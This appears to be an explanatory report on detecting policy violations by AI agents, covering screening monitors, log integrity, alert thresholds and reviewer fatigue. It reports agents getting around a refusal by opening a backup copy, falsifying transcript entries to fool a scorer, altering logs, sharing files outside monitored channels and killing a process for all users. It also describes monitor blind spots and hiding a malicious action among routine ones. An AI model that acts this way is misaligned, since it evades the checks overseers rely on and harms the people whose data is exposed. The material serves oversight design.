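The system first removes sensitive details such as access keys and user identities. A small model then screens the runs and drops those that look harmless. A more capable model assesses the rest using additional context, such as the person's role and what they are authorised to do. Both models return a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score.

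In the payroll case, the screening model might flag the run because the agent opened a backup copy after a refusal. The second model would find that budget agents have no permission to read salaries and raise an alert. If an agent authorised to audit payroll records took the same steps, the second model might clear it.

Suppose screening a run costs 1 unit, reading it closely costs 20, and 5% of runs are read closely. The average cost is then 2 units per run (1 + 0.05 × 20), compared with 20 for reading every run closely. But recall falls, because violations missed in screening never reach the second model. If screening catches 90% of violations and the close reading confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 81%.

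Snowflake reports three sets of results:

- Over three weeks, the system examined about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to attack the company's systems as a test. The system initially found potentially risky activity for every one of these users, but issued no alerts once it had taken their authorised scope into account.
- In a separate trial, it examined about 12,000 runs by engineers and flagged three people. One case was real: an agent had ended a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled scanning a network.
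- In production, it processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which means fewer than 36 runs a day.

These are the vendor's own figures for a product it intends to sell. They suggest that context can prevent many false alerts, as the first trial was full of activity that would look alarming without it. However, a monitor that cleared everything done by authorised testers would have produced the same result. Snowflake does not report a harder test in which a tester went beyond the authorised scope.

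The figures also don't establish recall, the share of actual violations that the system caught. The system found one violation in the engineers' 12,000 runs, but that would be only a tenth of the total if there were ten. Snowflake had three other AI models review every run, including those the system had cleared, and sent cases where the models disagreed to people. This check is sensible, but it would overlook any violation that all three models misread in the same way, and the company does not say how many missed violations it found. Measuring recall requires runs that are already known to contain a violation, for instance because testers planted it.

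Snowflake also doesn't say how many of the daily flags in production are correct. The engineers' trial had too few flags to estimate this, only three, and its figure was a count of people rather than of runs, which the production rate is based on.

### Patterns across runs and agents

Like unplanned communication, some other violations can be detected only by looking at more than one run. Suppose an authorised payroll agent saves a salary summary to a shared folder, and a budget agent later copies figures from it. Neither run looks like a violation on its own, because the payroll agent was allowed to read the salaries and the budget agent only opened a shared file. A monitor has to link the two runs through the file and trace where its contents came from. The alert should name both agents, because stopping only the budget agent would leave the summary where other agents can read it.

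Agents can also be linked through accounts, payments or messages. METR's investigators traced messages on the agents' shared board to the runs that wrote them, which revealed coordination that would have been hard to see in separate transcripts. But some agents had exchanged files through outside services that the board's records did not cover. Marín and Chaudhary rate their system's coverage of collaboration between agents as low, because it keeps a separate history for each agent.

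Detecting violations gets harder when agents from different companies work together. Arora told The Indian Express that neither company can see everything, because half of the activity happens on the other's system. He thinks good tools for this do not yet exist.

### The agent's own report

An agent can also check itself and ask for help. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a supply-chain system for supermarkets. Before each consequential action, the agent reads the rules that apply and decides whether to proceed, change its plan or escalate to a person. When it escalates, it gives the reviewer the intended action, the rule concerned and its reasoning.

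The test consisted of four scripted scenarios, each run ten times with different wording. The agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs (95%), and all 19 of their escalations were warranted. Bandara and colleagues emphasise the absence of false escalations, but escalating would have been wrong in only 20 of the runs. If those 20 runs were independent, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying false-escalation rate of up to about 14%. Because they were rewordings of only two scenarios, the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies.

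One of the two errors matters more than the overall score suggests, because in one of ten runs an agent tried to place a $45,000 order that needed human approval and failed to escalate it. In both errors, the agent found the right rules and noticed the conflict but then reasoned incorrectly about what to do, so asking the same agent to check again might not help. A separate fixed rule on orders above $10,000 would help, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding such enforcement where a company needs certainty.

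Bandara and colleagues did not include an external monitor in their test, so it cannot support their conclusion that agents that govern themselves comply more robustly than agents under external controls.

Self-correction can also keep people from learning about a problem. In one scenario, a user entered deliberately misleading input to steer the agent towards an unapproved supplier. The agent usually switched to an approved supplier and continued, leaving a log entry but alerting nobody. This avoided a bad purchase, but the company's security staff would not have learned that someone was trying to manipulate the agent. An alert system should therefore use an agent's reports as an extra source, but never treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened.

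### Checking before or after an action

Checking an action before it happens can prevent the harm altogether, but it delays the agent by an amount that depends on the method. Kaptein and colleagues expect that checking up to a few hundred policies would add little to the time the agent's language model takes. In Bandara and colleagues' test, the agent's reasoning about the rules added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. That delay is trivial for a supermarket order, but it would add about 65 seconds to a run with 100 such actions. Each check also costs money, because a model has to read the rules again.

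A later check does not delay the agent, can cover many actions at once and can draw on more of the run. But *Cadence* warns that a severe error may spread beyond repair before the check finishes. It also criticises the tool Wink for inspecting coding agents at fixed intervals, which means it checks a healthy agent as often as one that is going wrong. Checking more often after a refusal or another warning sign would make better use of the same resources.

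*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of agents that control physical machines, suggests that checks made before an action and checks made during it are not interchangeable. An action can be acceptable when a monitor approves it and become a violation when conditions change. Three of the methods compared in the study checked each action in advance against a context-aware policy, and each stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for simpler static rules. Two of the three did not monitor actions after they began, so they detected none of the violations that arose during execution. The third did, and detected 61.3% of them.

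Detecting a violation does not guarantee that anyone stops it. In MI9's synthetic scenarios, detection was almost perfect, but the system blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete. Per-action checks can also fail at any of the failure points METR found in its own monitor, from the monitoring criteria to human review.

A reasonable compromise is to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them and review the others afterwards. The payroll agent could then read and draft at full speed, but would have to wait for a check before sending the budget to thirty managers. This single delay would last a few seconds if a model made the check, and longer if a person had to approve.

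### Keeping the agent away from the records

All of these methods depend on the records the monitor reads. If the agent can edit those records, it can make a violation look like ordinary work, and even an otherwise perfect monitor will clear it. Arora called this "a real weak point" in his comments on the Hugging Face breach.

METR reported that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset "expressed clear interest" in tampering with their transcripts. It found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and all of those it noticed were small, obvious tests. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, but neither is a count of attempts. The press claim about that breach, that roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with their activity records, therefore goes further than METR's findings. The claim that the agents wanted to hide what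 they had done also needs qualifying, because in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer they believed was marking their work, not to deceive people.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the METR report, adds that agents altered some logs within their reach. The investigators' transcripts were unaffected because they came from another source, and the investigators saw no successful edit of that source during the period they studied. Storing the main record where the agent cannot write to it therefore offered protection.

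As the falsified entries show, a secure log can still contain false information if the agent controls what goes into it. The log in Bandara and colleagues' system has the same weakness. It accepts only new entries, so nobody can quietly rewrite old ones, but the agent supplies the reasoning that the log preserves. The record of an action should come from the system that carried it out. In the payroll case, that is the file server's record of who opened the backup copy. A monitor can compare this record with the agent's account and raise an alert when the two differ.

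Some gaps will have innocent causes. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. A monitor should mark any run with gaps as incomplete, so that reviewers do not mistake missing evidence for good behaviour.

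## Where to set the alert threshold

Most monitors score each run, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to alert a person. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless runs. Whether to lower it depends on how rare violations are, how much harm an alert can still prevent, and how much time reviewers have.

### How rarity limits precision

The precision formula from the first section is π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*), where π is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the denominator, π*r* is the share of all runs that produce true alerts, and (1 − π)*f* is the share that produce false alerts.

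Suppose a company has 18,000 runs a day, the volume Snowflake reports, and 3 of them contain a violation. The error rates below are also assumptions, for one monitor at two thresholds.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False-positive rate | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| True alerts a day | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| False alerts a day | 36 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 7% | 33% |
| Missed violations a day | 0.3 | 1.2 |

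The strict setting removes nine-tenths of the false alerts, but the company misses four times as many violations.

The ratio of true to false alerts shows why the false-positive rate matters so much:

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

In this example the first factor is about 1 in 6,000. Perfect recall would raise the loose setting's precision only from 7.0% to 7.7%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 13%. To reach Mavračić's target of 90% precision, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 could raise only one false alert in about 60,000 harmless runs.

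Computer security faced this problem long before AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson admitted that the base rate was subjective. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and that people were still unclear about how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. Judging whole runs instead of single log entries makes the task somewhat easier because there are fewer harmless items to misjudge.

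Precision can look misleadingly high in tests, because test sets contain so many violations. In the prompt-injection part of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), 1,881 of 2,828 runs are harmful. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the benchmark's limit, would have a precision of 95% on those runs. On the company's 18,000 daily runs, the same monitor would raise about 1,800 false alerts, and its precision would be 0.15%. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

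### When an alert is worth its cost

Low precision is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold. Let *p* be the probability, given the monitor's evidence, that a run contains a violation. Let *B* be the harm that an alert would avert if the violation is real, and *C* the cost of reviewing the alert, including the interruption. On average the alert averts *pB* and costs *C*, so it is worth sending when *pB* is greater than *C*. The threshold is therefore:

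$$p^* = \frac{C}{B}$$

If a review costs $25 and a timely alert would avert $1,000 of harm, the threshold is $25/$1,000, or 2.5%. An alert can therefore be worthwhile even when the run is very probably harmless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) makes the same point about banks, which may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan's general formula gives each combination of decision and outcome its own cost, and reduces to *C*/*B* when a review costs the same whether or not the violation is real.

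*B* also depends on the reviewers. If they stop only half of the real violations they are told about, *B* halves and the threshold doubles.

Any threshold implies a judgement about harm, even if nobody has stated one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. (*B* is then five times *C*, because the biopsy's own cost comes out of the benefit.)

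Average precision is a poor guide for setting the threshold because the rule applies to the borderline run. Moving from the strict to the loose setting adds 33.3 alerts a day and finds 0.9 more violations. Only 2.7% of the additional alerts are real, well below the loose setting's average of 7%. At 15 minutes per alert, reviewers spend more than 9 hours on the additional alerts for each additional violation they find. The change is worthwhile only if averting a violation is worth more than 37 reviews.

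The same calculation shows which choice is cheapest for any value of *B*, if reviewers have unlimited time and recognise every violation they examine:

| Harm averted, as a multiple of the cost of one review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 | No alerts |
| 3 to 37 | Strict setting |
| 37 to about 60,000 | Loose setting |
| More than about 60,000 | A person reviews every run |

### Different thresholds for different harms

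A single threshold would be too low for some events and too high for others. The dollar values below are invented, and each review again costs $25.

| Event | Harm an alert would avert | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent overwrites a draft that has saved versions | $10 | Never alert |
| Flight scheduler orders computers; the order can still be cancelled | $500 | 5% |
| Payroll agent opens the backup copy; the budget has not gone out | $10,000 | 0.25% |
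| Thirty managers have received the salaries | $2,000 | 1.25% |

The last event is more severe than the one above it but has a higher threshold, because an alert can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. An alert before an irreversible action could prevent nearly all the harm, so even a faint suspicion justifies one. In practice, the company would still send an alert about the thirty managers, because the mail server's record would leave little doubt that the violation had occurred.

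The threshold also depends on what the alert triggers. Stopping a run is more disruptive than asking someone to look at it, so it should require a higher probability of a violation. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector of leaks by AI agents, sets a separate, stricter threshold for halting an agent. At that threshold, the detector flags only 0.1% of actions in runs where the agent refuses to leak, but it catches just 26% of leaking runs by the time of the first leak.

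A false positive can be much less disruptive when it blocks only a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which an AI model checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they happen. The agent receives the reason for each block and looks for a safer method, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. The system escalates to a person only after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total.

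Its published error rates show the trade-off in practice. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. These figures are for a checker running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model could do better or worse.

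Anthropic considers a 17% error rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully.

Auto mode already treats actions differently according to the damage they could do. File reads go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project, which version control can reverse. The checking model examines almost everything else. This works well for preventing damage to files but poorly for preventing disclosure, because when the payroll agent opened the backup copy, that would count as a harmless read.

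### Reviewer time

At 15 minutes an alert, the loose setting requires 9.7 hours of review a day and the strict setting about 1.4. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. One reviewer with 7 hours a day could properly examine only 72% of the loose setting's alerts. If the reviewer chose those alerts at random, they would include about 2.0 violations a day. Under the strict setting, the reviewer would examine 1.8 violations a day in a fifth of the time.

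Taking the highest-scoring alerts first would work better, but it amounts to raising the threshold without telling anyone, and it leaves the company with a misleading record. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, an organisation responds to the errors it detects, while undetected errors increase with volume. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming saturated before people can intervene.

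Alerts can wait a long time even when reviewers have enough hours in total. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard waiting-time formula to people who check AI output. In its simplest form, for one reviewer who clears μ alerts an hour when λ arrive, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

A reviewer who spends an average of 15 minutes on each alert can clear 4 an hour. If 3.6 arrive an hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 2.5 hours. Reducing arrivals by 44%, to 2 an hour, cuts that time by 80%, to half an hour. If the loose setting's alerts all arrived during an eight-hour day, there would be 4.8 an hour, and the queue would keep growing. The strict setting would produce about 0.7 an hour over the same day, with an average time of 18 minutes.

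Delay also changes the cost rule, because an alert that could have stopped the payroll agent from sending the budget will prevent much less harm if somebody reads it 2.5 hours later. So a threshold low enough to fill the queue reduces the value of every alert in it.

The formula assumes one reviewer who takes alerts in order of arrival and works without breaks. It also assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times are exponentially distributed, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the queue has had time to settle. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the 2.5 hours would fall to about 1.4.

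Bursts of alerts lengthen the delay. If ten alerts reach an idle reviewer together, the last will take an average of 2.5 hours to finish, however quiet the rest of the day is. Bursts are likely with agents because one faulty update can cause the same mistake in many runs. Alerts can also cluster within a run. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, flags would have affected about 69% of runs if they were independent, but they affected only 59% because some runs had several. Bartolucci and Vivo point to a standard correction for irregular arrivals. If the gaps between alerts had four times the variance assumed in the simple model, the 2.5 hours would become about 5.9. Combining alerts that share a cause would help, as would a separate queue for the most severe.

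A busy reviewer also has a reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one AI draft delays every other task, so the best threshold for checking rises with congestion. In one of their calculations, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts became more common. The reviewer becomes more selective just when more drafts deserve attention. A company could let its threshold for minor events rise during busy periods, but keep the threshold for severe events fixed and reserve reviewer time for them.

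Sending more actions to reviewers can reduce safety if it makes them less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then steadily less so. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. The result follows from the assumed decline, and no human reviewers took part.

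### Where the inputs can be wrong

The loose setting's precision depends heavily on the assumption of 3 violations a day. It would be below 1% if the true number were 0.3 and about 43% if it were 30. Reviewing alerts cannot establish the true number, because it leaves out the violations that the monitor missed.

The base rate also affects what a monitor's score means. Suppose half the runs in a monitor's training data contained violations, and the monitor gives a new run a 99% probability of containing one. Elkan shows how to correct this figure for a different base rate. With 3 violations in 18,000 runs, the 99% becomes about 1.6%, which is below the 5% threshold for the flight scheduler but above the 0.25% threshold for the payroll agent. The correction assumes that violations and harmless runs each look as they did in training and that only their proportions have changed. A language model's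 stated confidence may not be a real probability. It is safer to review a sample of runs near a proposed cut-off and count how many contain violations.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read an AI model's internal activity while it worked as an agent. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. The results also show that ranking unsafe attempts above safe ones does not guarantee a usable alarm. One monitor ranked them well, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because the study had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance.

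Confirming a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. Confirming the loose setting's rate takes about 1,500, and confirming the strict setting's takes about 15,000. The company with 18,000 runs a day could collect these quickly, although repeated runs of one task would not count as independent. A company with 50 runs a day would need about ten months for the strict setting, and its agents would probably have changed by then. A new model, tool or type of task is a reason to test the threshold again.

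People also disagree about harm. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 deliberately difficult actions. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious reviewer labeled only 45 safe. Turan also assigned a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to missing an action that needed approval, and 50 to missing one that the system should have blocked. These penalties imply escalating an action when the chance that it needs approval exceeds about 17%, or the chance that it should be blocked exceeds about 2%. Escalating nearly everything gave the lowest total penalty, though Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change that result.

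Such disagreements do not always affect the decision. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. Suppose the company's lawyers think preventing a violation is worth 100 reviews and its engineers think it is worth 50. Both figures are above 37, so both groups should prefer the loose setting as long as enough reviewers are available. If the engineers said 10, the company would have to settle the disagreement before choosing a setting.

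### Who sets the threshold, and what to write down

Whoever sets the threshold may not suffer the harm from missed violations. If a company pays for every review but bears only a tenth of the damage from a violation, it has an incentive to set the threshold ten times too high. The employees whose salaries the payroll agent exposed would want a lower one. A software vendor might set it too low if it fears blame for missed violations and its customers pay for the reviews.

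Vendors' choices matter because many customers keep the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode is now the default in Claude Code. Customers can change which systems it trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows, but Anthropic writes the instructions for interpreting an action and judging whether the user authorised it.

For a company's own alerts, the owner of the data or system at risk is probably the best person to estimate the harm, including harm to outsiders. The security desk can supply the review time and the hours available, and the vendor should provide error rates at several thresholds. A senior manager who answers for the damage should set the threshold. Somebody also needs to speak for people who have no part in that decision, as a data protection officer could for the employees in the payroll case. Reviewers should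 be able to ask for a higher threshold so that they don't have to raise it informally by ignoring alerts.

The written record should include:

- the cut-off for each severity grade, whether it applies to actions or whole runs, and the response it triggers;
- the assumed base rate, recall and false-positive rate, with the date of each test and the number of runs behind it;
- the range of harm estimates, and who would suffer the harm;
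- the minutes needed for each review, the hours available, and what happens to alerts that exceed them;
- who approved the threshold, who objected, and which changes to the agent or its work require a new decision.

A temporary increase during a busy week belongs in the same record, with an expiry date, so that it doesn't become permanent by accident.

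## How false alarms and alert volume affect reviewers

The threshold calculations assume that a reviewer examines each alert with the same care, but in practice the number and quality of alerts change how people respond. A reviewer may have too little time to examine each one, may learn that most are false and stop answering, or may answer them all out of habit without reading them. People often use the term "alert fatigue" for any of these.

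In the payroll case, the alert about the backup copy could sit unopened in a queue. The reviewer could also dismiss it because the last thirty alerts about file access were false, or click "continue" out of habit after doing so all morning. Hiring a second reviewer would help with the queue but would do little about the distrust caused by false alarms.

### Too little time

Intensive-care wards show how frequent alerts can become. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five units over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.6 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 a day per occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

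Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the sensors, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode.

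Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that alarms take up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working hours. More alarms probably mean more fatigue, but according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, nobody has established how strong the link is, and researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

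Industrial plants have numerical guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. The best-known source is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Two later standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, built on it. Process Engineering's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity* reproduces EEMUA's bands for the average rate:

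| Average rate | EEMUA's description |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Fewer than 2 in 10 minutes | Manageable |
| More than 5 in 10 minutes | Likely over-demanding |
| More than 10 in 10 minutes | Very likely unacceptable |

The guidance treats bursts of alarms separately from average alarm rates, which can hide them completely. VanCamp explains in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that an "alarm flood" begins when more than 10 new alarms arrive within 10 minutes and, under EEMUA's definition, lasts until fewer than 5 arrive in a 10-minute period.

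These numbers have a weaker basis than their wide use suggests. VanCamp, who works for a control-system vendor and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of committee members' companies and that more research on operators is needed. *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs* traces the target of one alarm in 10 minutes to a 1998 survey. Others multiplied it into six an hour and then about 150 a day, but the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 dropped the daily figure. Many plants also far exceeded the target. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) cites a British survey that found an average of about 5 alarms in 10 minutes.

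People can ignore alarms even when the rate is close to the limit. *Alarm handling*, an HPOG briefing note for the oil and gas industry, says operators routinely ignored alarms at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The alarms arrived at 300 to 400 a day, or 2 to 3 every 10 minutes, which is only slightly above the "manageable" band. During one incident, the plant's alarm system produced 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute.

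The guidance is for control-room operators in process industries such as refining and chemicals. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recognises the European version of IEC 62682 as good practice for those industries. The principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* require every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

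An operator who sees a high-pressure alarm may know which valve to close, but a reviewer who receives an alert about an agent usually has to find out what happened first. If that takes 15 minutes, EEMUA's "acceptable" rate of six alerts an hour would create 90 minutes of work every hour. A company that runs agents can borrow the practice of tracking bursts of alerts and requiring a defined response, but it has to work out its own acceptable rate.

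### Learned distrust

People also adjust to how often an alarm has been right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that matched the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

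*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest but statistically significant effects. Marking an alert as urgent may therefore not make up for a history of false alerts.

Matching causes reviewers to miss many true alerts when they cannot tell them from false ones in advance. The previous section compared a loose setting, which sends 2.7 true alerts a day at 7% precision, with a strict one, which sends 1.8 at 33%. If reviewers opened 7% of alerts under the loose setting and 33% under the strict one, they would reach 0.19 and 0.6 violations a day, respectively. The strict setting would therefore lead to about three times as many interventions, even though its monitor detects fewer violations. This estimate applies a laboratory result to alarms much less reliable than those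 the students received, and professionals who can see some of the evidence before opening an alert should do better than chance.

For their peer-reviewed study *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. The study did not measure error rates, and the 99% in its title is one analyst's estimate.

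Much of what analysts called false was what one of them named a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected a condition but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, one tool kept accurately reporting outdated versions of Java to companies that had decided to keep them. An alert about an AI agent with unusual but approved access would also be a benign trigger. Reviewers could learn to ignore later alerts after seeing such an alert, even if the monitor's designers counted it as a success.

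Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware, and the company's security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Distrust may explain both decisions, though the account does not establish this.

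Distrust of alerts can start with the people who pass them on. An engineer at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raised many to be safe. This protects the analysts from blame for missing a real problem, but the customer has to read the extra alarms.

### Habitual approval

Reviewers can also respond to every alert and prevent nothing if they approve whatever appears. There are two decades of evidence on a similar problem in hospital prescribing systems, which warn doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions but let them override the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

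Those override rates alone do not show that doctors were careless, because clinicians who reviewed the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. In one study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode drug-allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

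Some of the inappropriate overrides appear to have hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs after such overrides, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found an increase. These findings don't show how many doctors clicked through without reading, because a doctor who reads a warning and misjudges it leaves the same record.

The equivalent figure for agents is the share of permission requests that users approve, which Anthropic puts at 93% in its account of Claude Code's auto mode. The requests therefore seldom change what the agent does, which is a good reason to ask whether all of them are necessary. But the approval rate doesn't measure whether users read the requests.

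Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses those 20 and another 50 that are safe but unwanted, and so approves 93%. An inattentive user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to compare how often each user refuses risky requests with how often they refuse routine ones, as researchers did with the drug alerts.

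Permission requests probably encourage the habit more than alerts do, because the agent stops until the user answers, and approving is the quickest way to let it continue. The easy response to an alert is to dismiss it.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, introduced in the previous section, shows how escalating more actions to a tiring reviewer could make an agent less safe. It uses 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

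A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the guard escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on its place in the sequence of reviews, ℓ:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews completed before fatigue sets in. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 35th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

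A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold means the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but it also gives the reviewer more to review and so makes fatigue more likely. Suppose the 60th action in a session is dangerous. If the guard escalates every action, the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching the dangerous one. If the guard escalates only half of the earlier actions, the reviewer reaches the dangerous one at about the 30th review and has a 90% chance of catching it, provided the guard escalates it.

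Turan ran the simulation for many thresholds and three capacities:

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, safety is highest when fewer than all actions are escalated. Turan states that this result comes from modelling on scored data, not from a study of people, and nobody has fitted the assumed decline in attention to human reviewers. The levels also depend on a deliberately difficult set of actions and a weak guard. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, so real reviewers would probably let more unsafe actions through.

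The order of the reviews matters as much as their number. In the model, harmless escalations reduce safety only when they come before a dangerous one. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest actions first, extra escalations at the end of the queue would never reduce safety, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. A team reviewing alerts can often choose this order, but a reviewer approving an agent's actions usually can't, because the agent waits for each approval and its requests come one at a time.

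An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When the guard escalates only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 routine actions. This comparison favours the selective guard because it depends on the guard always escalating the malicious action.

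Turan's formula covers only one way reviewers fail. The simulated reviewer never runs out of time, and tires just as quickly whether the escalations are mostly real or mostly false. Bliss's students, by contrast, responded differently depending on how reliable the alarms were. A model of an actual security desk would need to include both fatigue and the effect of alarm reliability.

### Ways to reduce the load

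Merging duplicate alerts is a sensible first step, because a few sources often produce most of the alerts. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms made up 85% of alarm activity. Honeywell's *Synopsis* reports that engineers at the Sizewell nuclear power station in England cut 696 alarms to 233 by applying a rule of "one cause, one alarm" to four duplicate sets of protection equipment. Operators there had grown used to frequent alarms and resisted reductions.

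One faulty update might cause 40 agent runs to request the same forbidden file, and a single alert could list them all. If one of those runs then finds an unlocked backup copy, reviewers could miss the new event because it is added to the existing alert. A merged alert should reopen when any run in it takes a new kind of action or reaches a higher severity grade.

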